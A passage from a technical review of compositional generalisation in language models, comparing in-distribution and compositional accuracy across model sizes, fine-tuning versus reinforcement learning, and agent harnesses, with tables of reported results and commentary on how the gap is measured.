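|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 60M | 88.7% | 27.8% | 82.5% | 68.3% | 40.3% | 37.4% |
| T5-Base | 90.5% | 31.8% | 84.8% | 69.2% | 40.0% | 41.4% |
| T5-Large | 90.5% | 38.7% | 86.1% | 71.1% | 36.7% | 31.0% |
| T5 3B | 89.6% | 39.4% | 80.4% | 67.0% | 39.4% | 36.8% |
| T5 11B | 89.8% | 36.7% | 82.5% | 67.6% | 38.5% | 34.8% |
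| PaLM 8B | 90.6% | 34.0% | 86.3% | 69.6% | 43.6% | 33.2% |
| PaLM 62B | 93.6% | 53.4% | 85.1% | 72.7% | 44.2% | 37.6% |

The largest T5 has about 180 times as many parameters as the smallest, but their accuracies were within three points of each other on every test except CFQ. On CFQ, larger models did better in both families, and the absolute gap fell from 72 to 63 points across the T5 models and from 66 to 46 points between the two PaLM models. Qiu and colleagues concluded that fully fine-tuning larger models was unlikely to solve the problem. Each figure comes from a single training run per split, so small differences between neighbouring sizes mean little.

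Larger models made different mistakes from smaller ones. They left fewer brackets unbalanced on most splits, but after fine-tuning they were more likely to repeat patterns from the training set. The largest T5 made the "Team Meeting" error described earlier, while the smallest T5 correctly looked up the team. Asked "what river flows through m0" in GeoQuery, the largest T5 used the symbol for being located in a place instead of the one for crossing it. The wrong sequence of symbols occurs 51 times in the training answers and the right one four times. In 72% of this model's errors on that split, the sequence it wrote was more common in training than the correct one.

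Prompt tuning, which leaves the pretrained model unchanged, gave a different trend with the same T5 models. On GeoQuery's TMCD splits, accuracy rose from 55.0% for the smallest model to 81.2% for the largest, compared with 67.6% for the largest model with fine-tuning. Prompt tuning did not outperform fine-tuning on the cross-domain test of SMCalFlow-CS, where its accuracy rose only from 0% to 11.2%. The GeoQuery result nevertheless shows that the flat scores in the table depend on how T5 was adapted, not only on the model itself.

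### Was there room to improve?

ID accuracy was also nearly flat under fine-tuning. Qiu and colleagues checked whether this was because scores were already at the maximum, and found that on COGS even the smallest T5 scored 100%.

For the other two datasets, they examined up to 20 questions that every model had answered wrongly. Faulty reference answers and missing symbols accounted for most of the ID errors on SMCalFlow-CS and about 30% of those on GeoQuery, but no more than about 15% of the compositional errors on either dataset. These problems therefore limited how far the ID scores could rise but left plenty of room for the compositional scores to improve. Other researchers had also raised the compositional scores of fine-tuned models considerably by generating extra training examples.

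To lower the ID scores, Qiu and colleagues then trained on 1,000 CFQ questions instead of about 96,000. This gave T5 room to improve on the ID test, but its accuracy still fell as the model grew. Saturation is therefore not the only reason fine-tuning gained so little from size, and the researchers did not explain the rest.

### In-context learning

When Qiu and colleagues put exemplars in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, PaLM's compositional accuracy rose with model size on every dataset. The gap is harder to summarise, so the next table gives it by all three formulas. These results are for prompts with exemplars that a search method chose using only the question. The scores for the largest model differ slightly from those in the earlier PaLM table, which came from development questions.

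| Test | PaLM size | ID | Compositional | Absolute gap (points) | Relative gap | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COGS | 8B | 44.8% | 32.1% | 12.7 | 28% | 0.54 |
| COGS | 62B | 63.2% | 44.8% | 18.4 | 29% | 0.75 |
| COGS | 540B | 77.1% | 58.8% | 18.3 | 24% | 0.86 |
| CFQ, MCD | 8B | 15.3% | 1.0% | 14.3 | 94% | 2.92 |
| CFQ, MCD | 62B | 33.2% | 4.3% | 28.9 | 87% | 2.41 |
| CFQ, MCD | 540B | 55.0% | 8.4% | 46.6 | 85% | 2.59 |
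| GeoQuery, template | 8B | 63.2% | 30.0% | 33.2 | 52% | 1.39 |
| GeoQuery, template | 62B | 81.4% | 64.1% | 17.3 | 21% | 0.90 |
| GeoQuery, template | 540B | 86.8% | 76.6% | 10.2 | 12% | 0.70 |

On the GeoQuery template splits, the gap shrinks with model size by every measure. On CFQ, the absolute gap more than triples, the relative gap falls, and the log-odds gap shows no steady trend. The CFQ results are roughly what we should expect if larger models are better at the task overall but new combinations add about as much difficulty as they do for smaller models.

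In most cases, the largest PaLM did worse with in-context learning than the smallest T5 did with fine-tuning, even though PaLM has 9,000 times as many parameters. On CFQ's MCD splits, PaLM scored 8.4% and T5 scored 27.8%. GeoQuery's length split was an exception, with PaLM at 57.9% and T5 at 40.3%. The comparison reflects the difference in methods more than the difference in size, because a CFQ prompt had room for only about 12 to 15 exemplars, whereas T5 trained on the whole training set.

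### Four families in 2022

Hosseini and colleagues studied only in-context learning. They tested OPT, BLOOM and CodeGen models with 350 million to about seven billion parameters, and two versions of OpenAI's Codex (Cushman and DaVinci). OPT's pretraining data was ordinary text, while the other three families' data also included program code.

In all four families, larger models had smaller relative gaps on GeoQuery's template split. Codex and CodeGen had the best compositional accuracy and the smallest relative gaps. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that pretraining on code may have helped because GeoQuery's answers resemble code.

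On SCAN and CFQ, every model outside the Codex family scored close to zero in all conditions, so there was no meaningful gap to measure. It is unclear why the Codex models did better. Training on code was not enough by itself, since CodeGen was also trained on code. The two Codex models were also the largest in the study, so the effect of size cannot be separated from that of training data. Hosseini and colleagues called for models that match in size and amount of training and differ only in the mix of data.

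The relative gap can also hide the effect of size. On SCAN, it was similar for the two Codex models, although the larger model, DaVinci, had a compositional accuracy of 16% and Cushman had 2%.

### Reconciling the two studies

One study found that size helped little and the other found that the gap shrank with size, but they mostly measured different things. The results that stayed flat or fell with size came from fine-tuning, which Hosseini and colleagues did not test. With in-context learning, larger models did better on new combinations in both studies. On the template splits of GeoQuery, PaLM's relative gap fell from 52% to 12%, which matches the trend in the other four families.

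The choice of measure explains much of the remaining difference. Qiu and colleagues plotted compositional accuracy, while Hosseini and colleagues plotted the share of ID accuracy that a model lost. PaLM's results on CFQ are consistent with both studies, because accuracy rose and the relative gap fell with model size, even though the absolute gap grew from 14 to 47 points. The ID conditions also differed, as only Hosseini and colleagues used the crossed design. Neither study shows that increasing size would close the gap on every split.

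### Combining by parts or by steps

The effect of size also depends on how the parts fit together. In *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?*, Xu, Shi and Liang (2024) gave models ten exemplars of two simple tasks and then asked for both at once. As the ID condition, they also tested each model with exemplars of the combined task. (This is a different Xu from the one whose grid task appears in the section on checking splits.)

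In some tasks, each operation applies to a different part of the input. For example, a model might have to capitalise words and add one to numbers, so that "684 cat" becomes "685 CAT". In others, one operation acts on the result of another, as when the model has to capitalise two words and swap them. The table gives accuracies for the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, in that order.

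| Combined task | Exemplars of simple tasks | Exemplars of combined task | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise a word, add one to a number | 74%, 69%, 97% | 99%, 100%, 100% | 25, 31, 3 |
| Capitalise two words and swap them | 7%, 1%, 37% | 96%, 98%, 100% | 89, 97, 63 |
| Swap two words and use the past tense | 0%, 1%, 62% | 86%, 95%, 98% | 86, 94, 36 |
| Add two numbers in words, capitalise the sum | 3%, 23%, 44% | 52%, 77%, 100% | 49, 54, 56 |
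| Add two numbers plus one, take a remainder | 0%, 1%, 1% | 13%, 13%, 12% | 13, 12, 11 |

The largest model almost closes the gap on the first task, which works by parts. The other four tasks work by steps. The largest Llama 2 did much better than the smallest on three of these four, and on capitalising and swapping, the newer Llama 3 scored 52% with 8 billion parameters and 72% with 70 billion. Xu and colleagues' conclusion that size generally does not help with such tasks therefore seems too strong for their data. Size clearly did not help on the last task, but the gap there is small only because the models could hardly do the task even with exemplars of the combined task.

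The gap alone can mislead when comparing models of different sizes. In the row for adding and capitalising, accuracy on the new combination rose from 3% to 44%, but the absolute gap grew because the in-distribution score rose slightly more.

Results also varied between families. The 65-billion-parameter version of Llama 1 scored 5% on a task that combined swapping two words with using the past tense, compared with 57% for the 7-billion version and 62% for the 70-billion Llama 2. Xu and colleagues suspect an unknown effect of pretraining. Each score comes from 100 questions, repeated three times, so random variation in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain differences this large. The paper calls its scoring exact match, but it gives credit for each matching word.

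Their explanation is that combining two tasks is easier when the tasks depend on separate features of the input. They prove a version of this for a one-layer network with a simplified form of attention, the mechanism by which Transformers relate the parts of a text. By the theorem's definition, a model can combine two tasks if it is at least as accurate with exemplars of both as with exemplars of either one alone, so a model could qualify without being accurate. The theorem therefore offers a reason for the contrast in the table but does not predict how large a model must be to succeed.

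### Many tasks from a few modules

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, avoided differences in pretraining by training small networks from scratch on tasks they generated themselves. They started with M modules, each a matrix (a table of numbers) with random entries. A task selects up to K of the modules, gives each a weight between 0.5 and 1, and applies their weighted sum to an input x, a list of 16 numbers:

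f(x) = Ω ReLU(z<sub>1</sub>Θ<sub>1</sub>x + z<sub>2</sub>Θ<sub>2</sub>x + … + z<sub>K</sub>Θ<sub>K</sub>x)

Each Θ is a selected module, and the matching z is its weight. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a final matrix that all the tasks share. The modules are the atoms, and each selection of modules is a compound. The number of possible compounds grows from 560 when choosing three modules out of 16 to 906,192 when choosing six out of 32.

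The network receives x and a description of the task and must produce f(x). Redhardt and colleagues trained it on some tasks and tested it on the rest. They scored it by R², which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for answers no better than always giving the average output.

The researchers held out between 12.5% and 99% of the tasks in their main experiments, and up to 99.9% in another experiment. Networks generalised better when they trained on more distinct tasks, whether the researchers held out a smaller share or made the whole family of tasks larger. The number of training tasks a network needed to pass an R² of 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks.

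The percentage of tasks held out is a poor guide to difficulty by itself. Holding out 99% of 1,000 tasks leaves ten for training, while holding out 99% of 100,000 leaves 1,000, which may be enough to learn a few dozen modules.

Given enough training tasks, larger networks also generalised better, even though they can memorise more. Redhardt and colleagues varied the number of neurons per layer and the number of layers. They also described the tasks in six ways, including a list of the weights, an instruction in words and a few examples of inputs and outputs. With 16 modules and up to three per task, R² on new tasks was between 0.95 and 1.00 for all six, though some descriptions required a larger network.

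A mathematical result suggests why size need not lead to memorisation. To store every task separately, a network would need a number of neurons that grows exponentially with the number of modules in a task. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network can instead approximate the general rule with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to M. Their construction first adds up the weighted modules and then multiplies the result by the input. An ordinary network has no multiplication step, but it can get the product of two numbers from squares:

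ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²) / 4

The network can approximate each square with a series of straight lines, which ReLU neurons produce easily. The proof shows that a compact solution exists, but not that training will find it. The paper describes identifying the conditions under which training finds this solution as an open problem.

They also found that a simple linear calculation could recover the selected modules from the internal activity of networks that generalised well. In networks that generalised badly, this information was less accessible in the deeper layers, even when the input stated it outright.

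### Which combinations training has to cover

More training tasks helped only if they covered the modules in the right way. Redhardt and colleagues tested several ways of choosing the tasks, again with 16 modules and up to three per task.

| Training tasks | Result on new tasks |
|---|---|
| A random selection that includes every module | Good |
| Every module appears equally often | Good |
| One module never appears | Poor |
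| Two groups of modules never appear together | Poor |
| A few modules appear far more often than the rest | Good |
| A few modules appear in very few tasks | Noticeably worse |

A network cannot learn a module that never appears in training. The fourth row is less obvious, because every module appears in combination with others. But if no training task links the two groups, two different sets of modules can produce identical training data and still give different answers on the new tasks. A larger model would not help, because the training data do not determine which answers are correct.

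The last two rows show that having some very rare modules did harm, while having some very common ones did not. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that a network can memorise the few tasks that contain a rare module. The "jump" split of SCAN is similar, since "jump" appears in training only as a standalone command. If the comparison holds, a size study on that split mainly tests how models handle a rare word, and a flat curve would not show that size fails to help with well-covered combinations.

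### From small networks to language models

Redhardt and colleagues repeated the main findings on a second family of tasks, in which a network had to choose the best action in a grid world with several preferences. Small Transformers also generalised to new combinations and needed fewer training tasks than the simpler networks. But the Transformer experiment varied the amount of data, not model size, so the evidence about size comes from the simpler networks. The standard simpler network has four layers of 1,024 neurons, with just over three million parameters in total.

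The tasks also differ from language in ways that probably make them easier. Every combination is a weighted sum, with no order or nesting, and the description usually specifies the task completely. Training uses fresh inputs throughout. R² can also be high when answers are only nearly right, so an R² of 0.95 could correspond to a much lower score on a test that requires exact answers.

The greatest difficulty is that the coverage conditions require knowing what the modules are. Redhardt and colleagues could count the modules because they created them. Nobody has a list of the modules behind web text, so an experimenter can't check whether a larger pretraining collection links them or merely repeats common combinations. The study shows that greater size and more varied data can be enough for a standard network to generalise, but it does not predict the size at which a language model would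 do so.

*COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result for small networks. In its tasks, a model must apply a sequence of transformations, such as moving or rotating, to coloured shapes on a grid. Networks with about a million parameters, trained from scratch, reached up to 81% on familiar pairs of transformations but no more than 0.1% on new pairs. Making the networks larger or adding training samples did not substantially help.

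The two studies may not conflict, because Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues added more grids for the same sequences of transformations, whereas Redhardt and colleagues added new combinations. The scoring also differed, as Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues counted a whole grid as wrong if any cell was wrong. An experiment that increased the number of distinct sequences could test whether the difference in added data explains the results.

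### o3 and Gemini 3 Pro on the grid tasks

Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues also gave the grid tasks to existing language models, with five examples in each prompt. In the ID conditions, the question used a pair of transformations that appeared in the examples, while in the compositional conditions it used a new pair. Some prompts named the transformations, as in "translate_up", and others used codes such as "t1", so the model had to work out what the codes meant. The table shows how many grids OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got entirely right.

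| Labels | Exemplars | o3, ID | o3, compositional | Gemini 3 Pro, ID | Gemini 3 Pro, compositional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Single transformations and pairs | 19/50 | 4/50 | 39/50 | 14/50 |
| Names | Pairs only | 18/50 | 0/50 | 35/50 | 11/50 |
| Codes | Single transformations and pairs | 13/50 | 8/50 | 28/50 | 18/50 |
| Codes | Pairs only | 20/50 | 1/50 | 27/50 | 4/49 |

Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than o3 in every column. In each row, its measured absolute gap is larger and its relative gap is smaller. In the first row, o3 fell from 38% to 8% and Gemini from 78% to 28%. If we treat the prompts as independent, those gaps are 30 ± 15 and 50 ± 17 points. They differ by 20 ± 23 points, so we cannot tell from these data which model has the larger absolute gap.

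The real uncertainty is probably greater. Each set of 50 prompts covers only five combinations of transformations, with ten examples of each, and the researchers sent each prompt only once. If results for prompts with the same combination have a modest correlation of 0.2, as assumed earlier for questions from the same template, Gemini's margin would grow from ±17 to about ±28 points.

The ID and compositional questions may also differ in difficulty. With named transformations, Gemini got 24 of 50 right when the question required a new sequence of three transformations, but only 14 of 50 when it required a new pair. Longer sequences should be harder, so the particular transformations in each set probably affected the scores. When codes replace the names, five exemplars may not be enough to work out what each code means if none of them shows a single transformation.

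Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues say these results confirm that scale alone does not solve their benchmark. The drop on new pairs is large for both models, but the experiment cannot show how it depends on size, because the models differ in training and come from different companies, which have not published the models' parameter counts. Stronger models have since overtaken both. A much better test would run the same prompts on several sizes from one openly available family, with many more combinations of transformations.

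## Comparing training methods and agent systems

Researchers compare training methods by changing the training and keeping the model the same. This makes the gap harder to interpret than in a fair comparison of model sizes, where the training stays the same.

A better method can raise both scores and still widen the absolute gap, as increasing PaLM's size did on CFQ.

Changing the training data can also change which test counts as in-distribution. Suppose one model trains on single operations, such as adding an item to a list, and another trains on sequences of five to ten operations. Their accuracies, which are invented, might be:

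| Test | Trained on single operations | Trained on sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 95% (ID) | 93% |
| Sequences of 5 to 10 operations | 40% (new) | 85% (ID) |
| Sequences of 30 operations | 5% (new) | 45% (new) |

The models' drops from their ID tests to the next test down aren't comparable. The first model's 55-point drop measures the difficulty of combining operations at all, while the second's 40-point drop measures the difficulty of longer sequences. Comparing the models row by row avoids this problem.

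*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* demonstrates the same problem with image models, some trained on the ImageNet dataset and others on the YFCC dataset. The YFCC models seemed to generalise better than expected to new images when ImageNet was the ID test, but the ImageNet models did when the ID test was YFCC. A model tends to score lower on an ID test that does not match its training data. This lowers its expected accuracy on new images, so its actual accuracy looks better by comparison.

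The proposed solution is to predict OOD accuracy from both ID tests at once:

logit(expected OOD) = w<sub>1</sub> × logit(ID<sub>1</sub>) + w<sub>2</sub> × logit(ID<sub>2</sub>) + b

In one comparison, this reduced the apparent advantage of the ImageNet models from 3.9 points to 0.6. Fitting the formula took 148 models, far more than most studies of language models train. A smaller study can still give every model both ID tests and report all the scores.

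### Adding reinforcement learning to fine-tuning

Fu and Liu compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and CFQ. Supervised fine-tuning rewards a model for predicting each symbol of the reference answer, so an answer can have mostly correct symbols and still combine the parts wrongly. Their reinforcement learning method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores whole answers instead.

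For each question, the model produces eight answers. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result determines how much the update raises or lowers that answer's probability. If two of the eight answers are correct and the reward is 1 or 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every answer gets zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The model must therefore sometimes answer correctly before this reward can make correct answers more common.

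Fu and Liu found that reinforcement learning was unstable without some fine-tuning first, so they compared fine-tuning alone with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

They also tried a reward with partial credit, which is 0.1 times the share of required symbols that appear in the answer plus 0.2 times the share of positions that fit the right pattern. If the correct answer is JUMP JUMP LTURN, the answer WALK WALK RUN earns 0.2 because it has the right pattern but none of the right symbols. The table shows accuracy on compositional splits, averaged over three runs.

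| Split | Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | Llama, GRPO (1 or 0) | Llama, GRPO (partial credit) | Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuning | Qwen, GRPO (1 or 0) | Qwen, GRPO (partial credit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 11.9% | 18.5% | 23.4% | 18.4% | 22.7% | 21.8% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0% | 71.5% | 70.7% | 78.1% | 79.1% | 78.8% |
| COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| GeoQuery, template | 50.4% | 52.5% | 52.1% | 73.7% | 75.3% | 77.9% |
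| GeoQuery, length | 43.2% | 45.9% | 46.2% | 28.2% | 32.1% | 33.8% |
| CFQ, average of three MCD splits | 81.1% | 83.1% | 83.9% | 78.7% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, and the simple reward did about as well as the detailed one. Some of the gains are tiny. GeoQuery's template split has 276 test questions, so Llama's gain of 2.1 points amounts to about six questions. Consistent improvement across datasets is better evidence than any of these small gains alone.

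Fu and Liu give no matching ID scores, so readers cannot calculate the gap for either method, though they can sometimes work out whether it shrank. On CFQ, Llama's compositional accuracy rose by up to 2.8 points, so the absolute gap shrank unless ID accuracy rose by at least as much. ID accuracy could not have risen that much if the fine-tuned model already scored above 97.2%. T5-Base scored 99.6% on CFQ's random split, so Llama's gap probably shrank.

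It is also slightly unclear which COGS test set Fu and Liu used. They list 3,000 test items, which is the size of the in-distribution test set, while the full generalisation set has 21,000. But scores of 81% to 84% look much more like generalisation scores, so they may have used a sample of the generalisation set.

### Copied patterns and repeated attempts

To find out what reinforcement learning had changed, Fu and Liu examined the wrong answers on CFQ and GeoQuery. They split each one into trigrams (runs of three consecutive symbols), left out those that also appeared in the correct answer, and counted how often the rest occurred in the training answers. These trigrams were more common in training when the wrong answer came from a fine-tuned model than when it came from one trained with reinforcement learning.

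This fits Qiu and colleagues' finding that the largest T5 often replaced a rare sequence of symbols with a common one. However, the two methods fail on different questions. If reinforcement learning mainly corrected the errors that came from copying, the remaining errors would contain fewer common trigrams even if the model's answers to the questions it still gets wrong had not changed.

The results for repeated attempts are more informative. Fu and Liu counted a question as solved if any of several sampled answers was correct.

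| Split | Attempts | Fine-tuning | GRPO (1 or 0) | GRPO (partial credit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 1 | 11.0% | 18.6% | 23.9% |
| SCAN, length | 10 | 23.8% | 23.8% | 24.4% |
| CFQ, third MCD split | 1 | 77.9% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| CFQ, third MCD split | 10 | 83.3% | 83.4% | 83.6% |

With ten attempts, reinforcement learning's advantage over fine-tuning almost disappears. Fu and Liu conclude that reinforcement learning mainly improves the ranking of possible answers. The fine-tuned model could already produce nearly as many correct answers, but it often gave a wrong one first.

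The gap therefore depends on the number of attempts. If in-distribution accuracy were 100% throughout, the partial-credit reward would reduce the gap on SCAN's length split from 89 to 76 points with one attempt, but by less than one point with ten. The improvement helps a user who takes the first answer, but it is weak evidence that the model has learned to make new combinations. Most of the benefit on this split also came from answers of 24 to 26 actions, just beyond the training maximum of 22.

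### Can reinforcement learning add new combinations?

*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) tested this with up to 512 attempts per question. It used a task on which the model scored zero before fine-tuning, so pretraining could contribute little. Each question gives the model three pairs of grids, and the model has to write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The program can use 119 operations, such as rotating or recolouring, and the researchers control how deeply they are nested.

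One study fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 450 programs with one operation and 100 two-level programs, which nested two operations. Given 64 attempts, one such model solved 20.4% of new two-level tasks. Reinforcement learning with GRPO added 2.1 points, but the difference was not detectable with 512 attempts. Reinforcement learning on a model fine-tuned only on single operations left its score on two-level tasks at 1% or less.

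The fine-tuning data mattered much more. Some two-level programs have a simpler equivalent. For example, flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees. Models trained on such programs solved less than 1% of the two-level tasks. Models trained on programs with no simpler equivalent averaged 18.3% when the three pairs of grids were also chosen to rule out most one-level solutions, and 6.9% when they were not. A model can therefore train on many apparent combinations and still learn little about combining transformations.

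Ma and Anand suggest that other studies found larger benefits from reinforcement learning because the models in those studies had already learned the relevant skills in pretraining. Their own result may not apply to models that reason at length, because they turned reasoning off in the main experiments. A version with computer-generated reasoning led to the same conclusion, but they did not test free exploration and backtracking.

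### From single operations to whole tasks

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the training method the same and varied what the model was trained on. Most of their tasks involve updating a data structure, such as a list. A single-operation question might require inserting 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero. The answer is [1, 2, 4, 3]. A whole task might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. The tasks have three structures.

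| Structure | Example | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Chain with one skill | Insert several values one after another | An early mistake spoils every later step |
| Chain with several skills | Mix insertions and deletions | The model must also switch between operations |
| Branches that merge | Summarise two halves of a list separately, then combine the summaries | The model must also retrieve results from earlier branches |

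One version of Qwen3-4B trained on single operations and another on whole tasks, both with GRPO and a reward of 1 or 0. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems had lengths of up to 30. Length is the starting size of the data structure and, for chains of operations, also the number of operations.

Training on single operations usually improved performance on those operations but carried over poorly to whole tasks. Training on whole tasks improved performance on whole tasks and worked about as well for single operations. The difference was greatest for branching tasks. All versions were almost perfect on single operations, but as whole tasks got longer, the accuracy of the version trained on single operations quickly fell to nearly zero. The version trained on whole tasks did much better, although its accuracy also fell sharply. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B showed the same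 asymmetry on chains with several skills.

Each whole task contains several operations, so the second version got more practice on operations in the same number of training steps. But the two versions were about equally accurate on single operations, so the extra practice probably doesn't explain the difference.

He and colleagues offer two explanations. Errors build up over a sequence, and a sequence leads to situations that are rare in single-operation training. They combine these in an upper limit on the failure rate:

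P(whole task fails) ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the error rate on single operations, and C measures how well the training covers the whole task. C is the largest ratio, across all situations, of the average number of times a situation comes up in a correct solution to its share of the single-operation training.

For a ten-step task, C is at least 10. With perfect coverage, a 1% error rate on single operations therefore means that at most 10% of whole tasks fail. But if one situation makes up a fifth of the steps and only 1% of the training, C is at least 2/0.01 = 200. The formula then limits the failure rate only to 200% or more, which is no guarantee.

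An extreme example shows why single-step accuracy is not enough to predict multi-step accuracy. Suppose the task is to insert the numbers 1 to 10 in order, and a model makes a mistake only when it adds 10 to a list of nine numbers. It gets 90% of the single insertions right, so multiplying the accuracies predicts that it will complete 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 35% of the ten-step tasks, but it fails all of them because each one includes that last insertion.

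Errors cannot build up in the other direction. If a mistake on the first step always makes the final answer wrong, a model that fails 5% of whole tasks can get at most 5% of first steps wrong. This explains why good performance on whole tasks usually implies good performance on the operations they begin with. The formulas give only worst-case bounds, so they don't show how much each cause contributed to the measured asymmetry.

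Ma and Anand found a weaker asymmetry with fine-tuning. Training on 250 three-level programs gave 6.0% on two-level tasks, while training on 250 two-level programs gave 2.2% on three-level tasks.

He and colleagues tested fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at both the training lengths and longer ones, a comparison missing from Fu and Liu's study. Fine-tuning on worked solutions did well at the training lengths but much worse beyond them, while reinforcement learning held up better. But the worked solutions came from fixed templates, so fine-tuning on more varied solutions might have generalised better.

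A small experiment with tool use showed the same asymmetry. Training on requests that needed one function call did not prepare the model well for requests that needed several. But some of the multi-call requests, such as looking up the weather in several cities, do not require the model to use the result of one call in the next, so they are a weaker test of combination than the data-structure tasks.

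### A program that splits the task

Developers now usually deploy language models inside a harness, which can change the gap without making the model itself any better at combining things. The most successful harness that Zhang and colleagues tested, which splits a long task among fresh model calls, is the Recursive Language Model (RLM). (A different Zhang led the two-hop study.)

The RLM stores a long document in a Python session instead of in the prompt. The main model reads samples of the document before writing code to divide it. Training adjusted only what the main model wrote, not the replies from the other calls.

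In one task, the system had to decide whether more of the questions in a list asked for a place or for a person. For a list of 787 questions, the main model wrote a program that sent them out for labelling in groups of 20 and counted the labels. It wrote essentially the same program for a list of 6,374 questions with different categories to compare. The number of calls rose from 41 to 321, but each call still had about 20 short questions to label.

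The next table compares Qwen3-30B-A3B on its own and in the RLM harness, before and after reinforcement learning on a mixture of the short tasks. Lengths are in tokens, and all scores are for the long tests, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Training length | Test length | Bare model, before → after | RLM, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCRv2 | 32,000–64,000 | 2–4 million | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.02 → 0.88 |
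| GraphWalks | Up to 128,000 | 256,000–1 million | 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.30 → 0.98 |
| LongBench Pro | 32,000 | 256,000 | 0.30 → 0.37 | 0.26 → 0.40 |
| OOLONG | 32,000 | 256,000 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.32 → 0.60 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 8,000 | 32,000 | 0.24 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.75 |
| Ada-LEval | 8,000 | 128,000 | 0.28 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.46 |

Neither the harness nor the training improved scores much alone. Averaged over the six tasks, training raised the bare model's score from 0.20 to 0.24 and the score of the model in the harness from 0.22 to 0.68. In separate experiments with training on one task at a time, the bare model often did better than the RLM on the short tasks but did not do as well on the long ones. The RLM's scores on long tasks stayed close to its scores on short ones. The bare model's larger gap therefore came partly from better ID performance.

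The bare model can normally take in about 262,000 tokens. The researchers had to extend this limit for longer documents, and the model scored zero on every MRCRv2 document of more than two million tokens, so some of its failures have little to do with combination. OOLONG-Pairs is a fairer comparison because its test documents fit easily within the normal limit. The RLM has a large lead there, but the test has only 20 questions. On Ada-LEval, which has 50 questions, its lead is 10 ± 19 points and could be due to chance.

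### Is each piece familiar?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the RLM generalises because each call is "locally in-distribution", meaning that the call receives a familiar input that the model can handle, though the input need not resemble its training data. This is looser than this field's definition of an ID test, and it makes the explanation partly circular. If a call counts as in-distribution because the model handles it well, being in-distribution cannot also explain why the model handles it well.

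In the first part of their check, they compared the main model's code and messages on each long task with those from training. Systems that kept the document outside the prompt usually repeated more of what they had written in training.

They then measured the accuracy of the separate calls for which they had correct answers. After training, calls that labelled OOLONG questions were 85.6% accurate on the short lists and 83.7% on the long ones, compared with 90.3% and 89.3% for OOLONG-Pairs. On Ada-LEval, where each call judged whether a candidate answer was relevant, accuracy fell from 93.4% to 83.0%. LongBench Pro had no correct answers for individual calls, and the system hardly ever made such calls on MRCRv2.

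The first check can be misleading without the second. Another harness, Pi, solved a short OOLONG problem by asking a helper to count two kinds of question, and the helper reported 12 and 1. On a file eight times as long, Pi made the same two requests, got the same two counts and gave the same final answer, which was now wrong. Pi's steps were almost identical to those in training, but the helper's counts were unreliable.

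The accuracy figures support the claim that the pieces are about equally easy on OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs. The experiment did not test whether the pieces were familiar from pretraining.

### The model or the whole system

A gap measured with a harness describes the whole system, including its instructions and the training in how to use them. A small gap therefore does not show that the model could do the same task in one pass.

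The model still does some of the combining, because it writes the program that splits the task and puts the results together. It has help from the RLM's instructions, which include planning how to divide the work and delegating the reading. When Zhang and colleagues removed the detailed advice on these steps, the results followed roughly the same trends except on MRCRv2, where the model learned a method that failed on longer documents.

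To find the source of a gap, researchers can run the same model with and without the harness, then run different models in the same harness. They should also test the individual model calls on both the ID and compositional tasks, as they would test the parts of a two-hop question. If the calls stay accurate but the final score falls, the problem is probably in how the system splits the task or combines the results.

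A small gap on longer versions of a task is also weak evidence of how well a system will do on other tasks. After training on the short tasks, Qwen3-30B-A3B in the RLM harness averaged 22.3% on eight harder benchmarks, up from 15.3%. The same model averaged 22.6% without the harness or this training.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a system could combine tasks it had already mastered. A 27-billion-parameter model trained to work in the RLM harness scored 97.5% on 87 tasks. They joined these tasks into chains of four, in which the system had to solve each task to unlock the next and had two attempts at each. Even with one attempt per task, multiplying the accuracies predicts 0.975<sup>4</sup> ≈ 90% success, but the system completed only 55.2% of the chains when it worked through all four tasks in one session.

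Further training taught the system to start a fresh session for each task, which raised its success rate from 55.2% to 77.5%. This training used chains of one to four artificial tasks, so the system had practised the structure of the test, although not with the same tasks. The higher score is therefore partly an in-distribution result, and the improvement does not show how well the system would handle a new way of joining tasks.

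## What a gap shows about systematic generalisation

A failure to combine known parts can produce a large gap, and a grasp of the rules can produce a small one, but either gap can have other causes. The other causes have different effects elsewhere in the data, so one more measurement is often enough to tell them apart.

### Other explanations for a large gap

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
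|---|---|
| Training did not determine the answers | The gap closes when training includes more words or phrases of the tested type, still without the tested combination |
| The model did not know the parts | It also fails on the parts alone, or on the controlled words in familiar roles |
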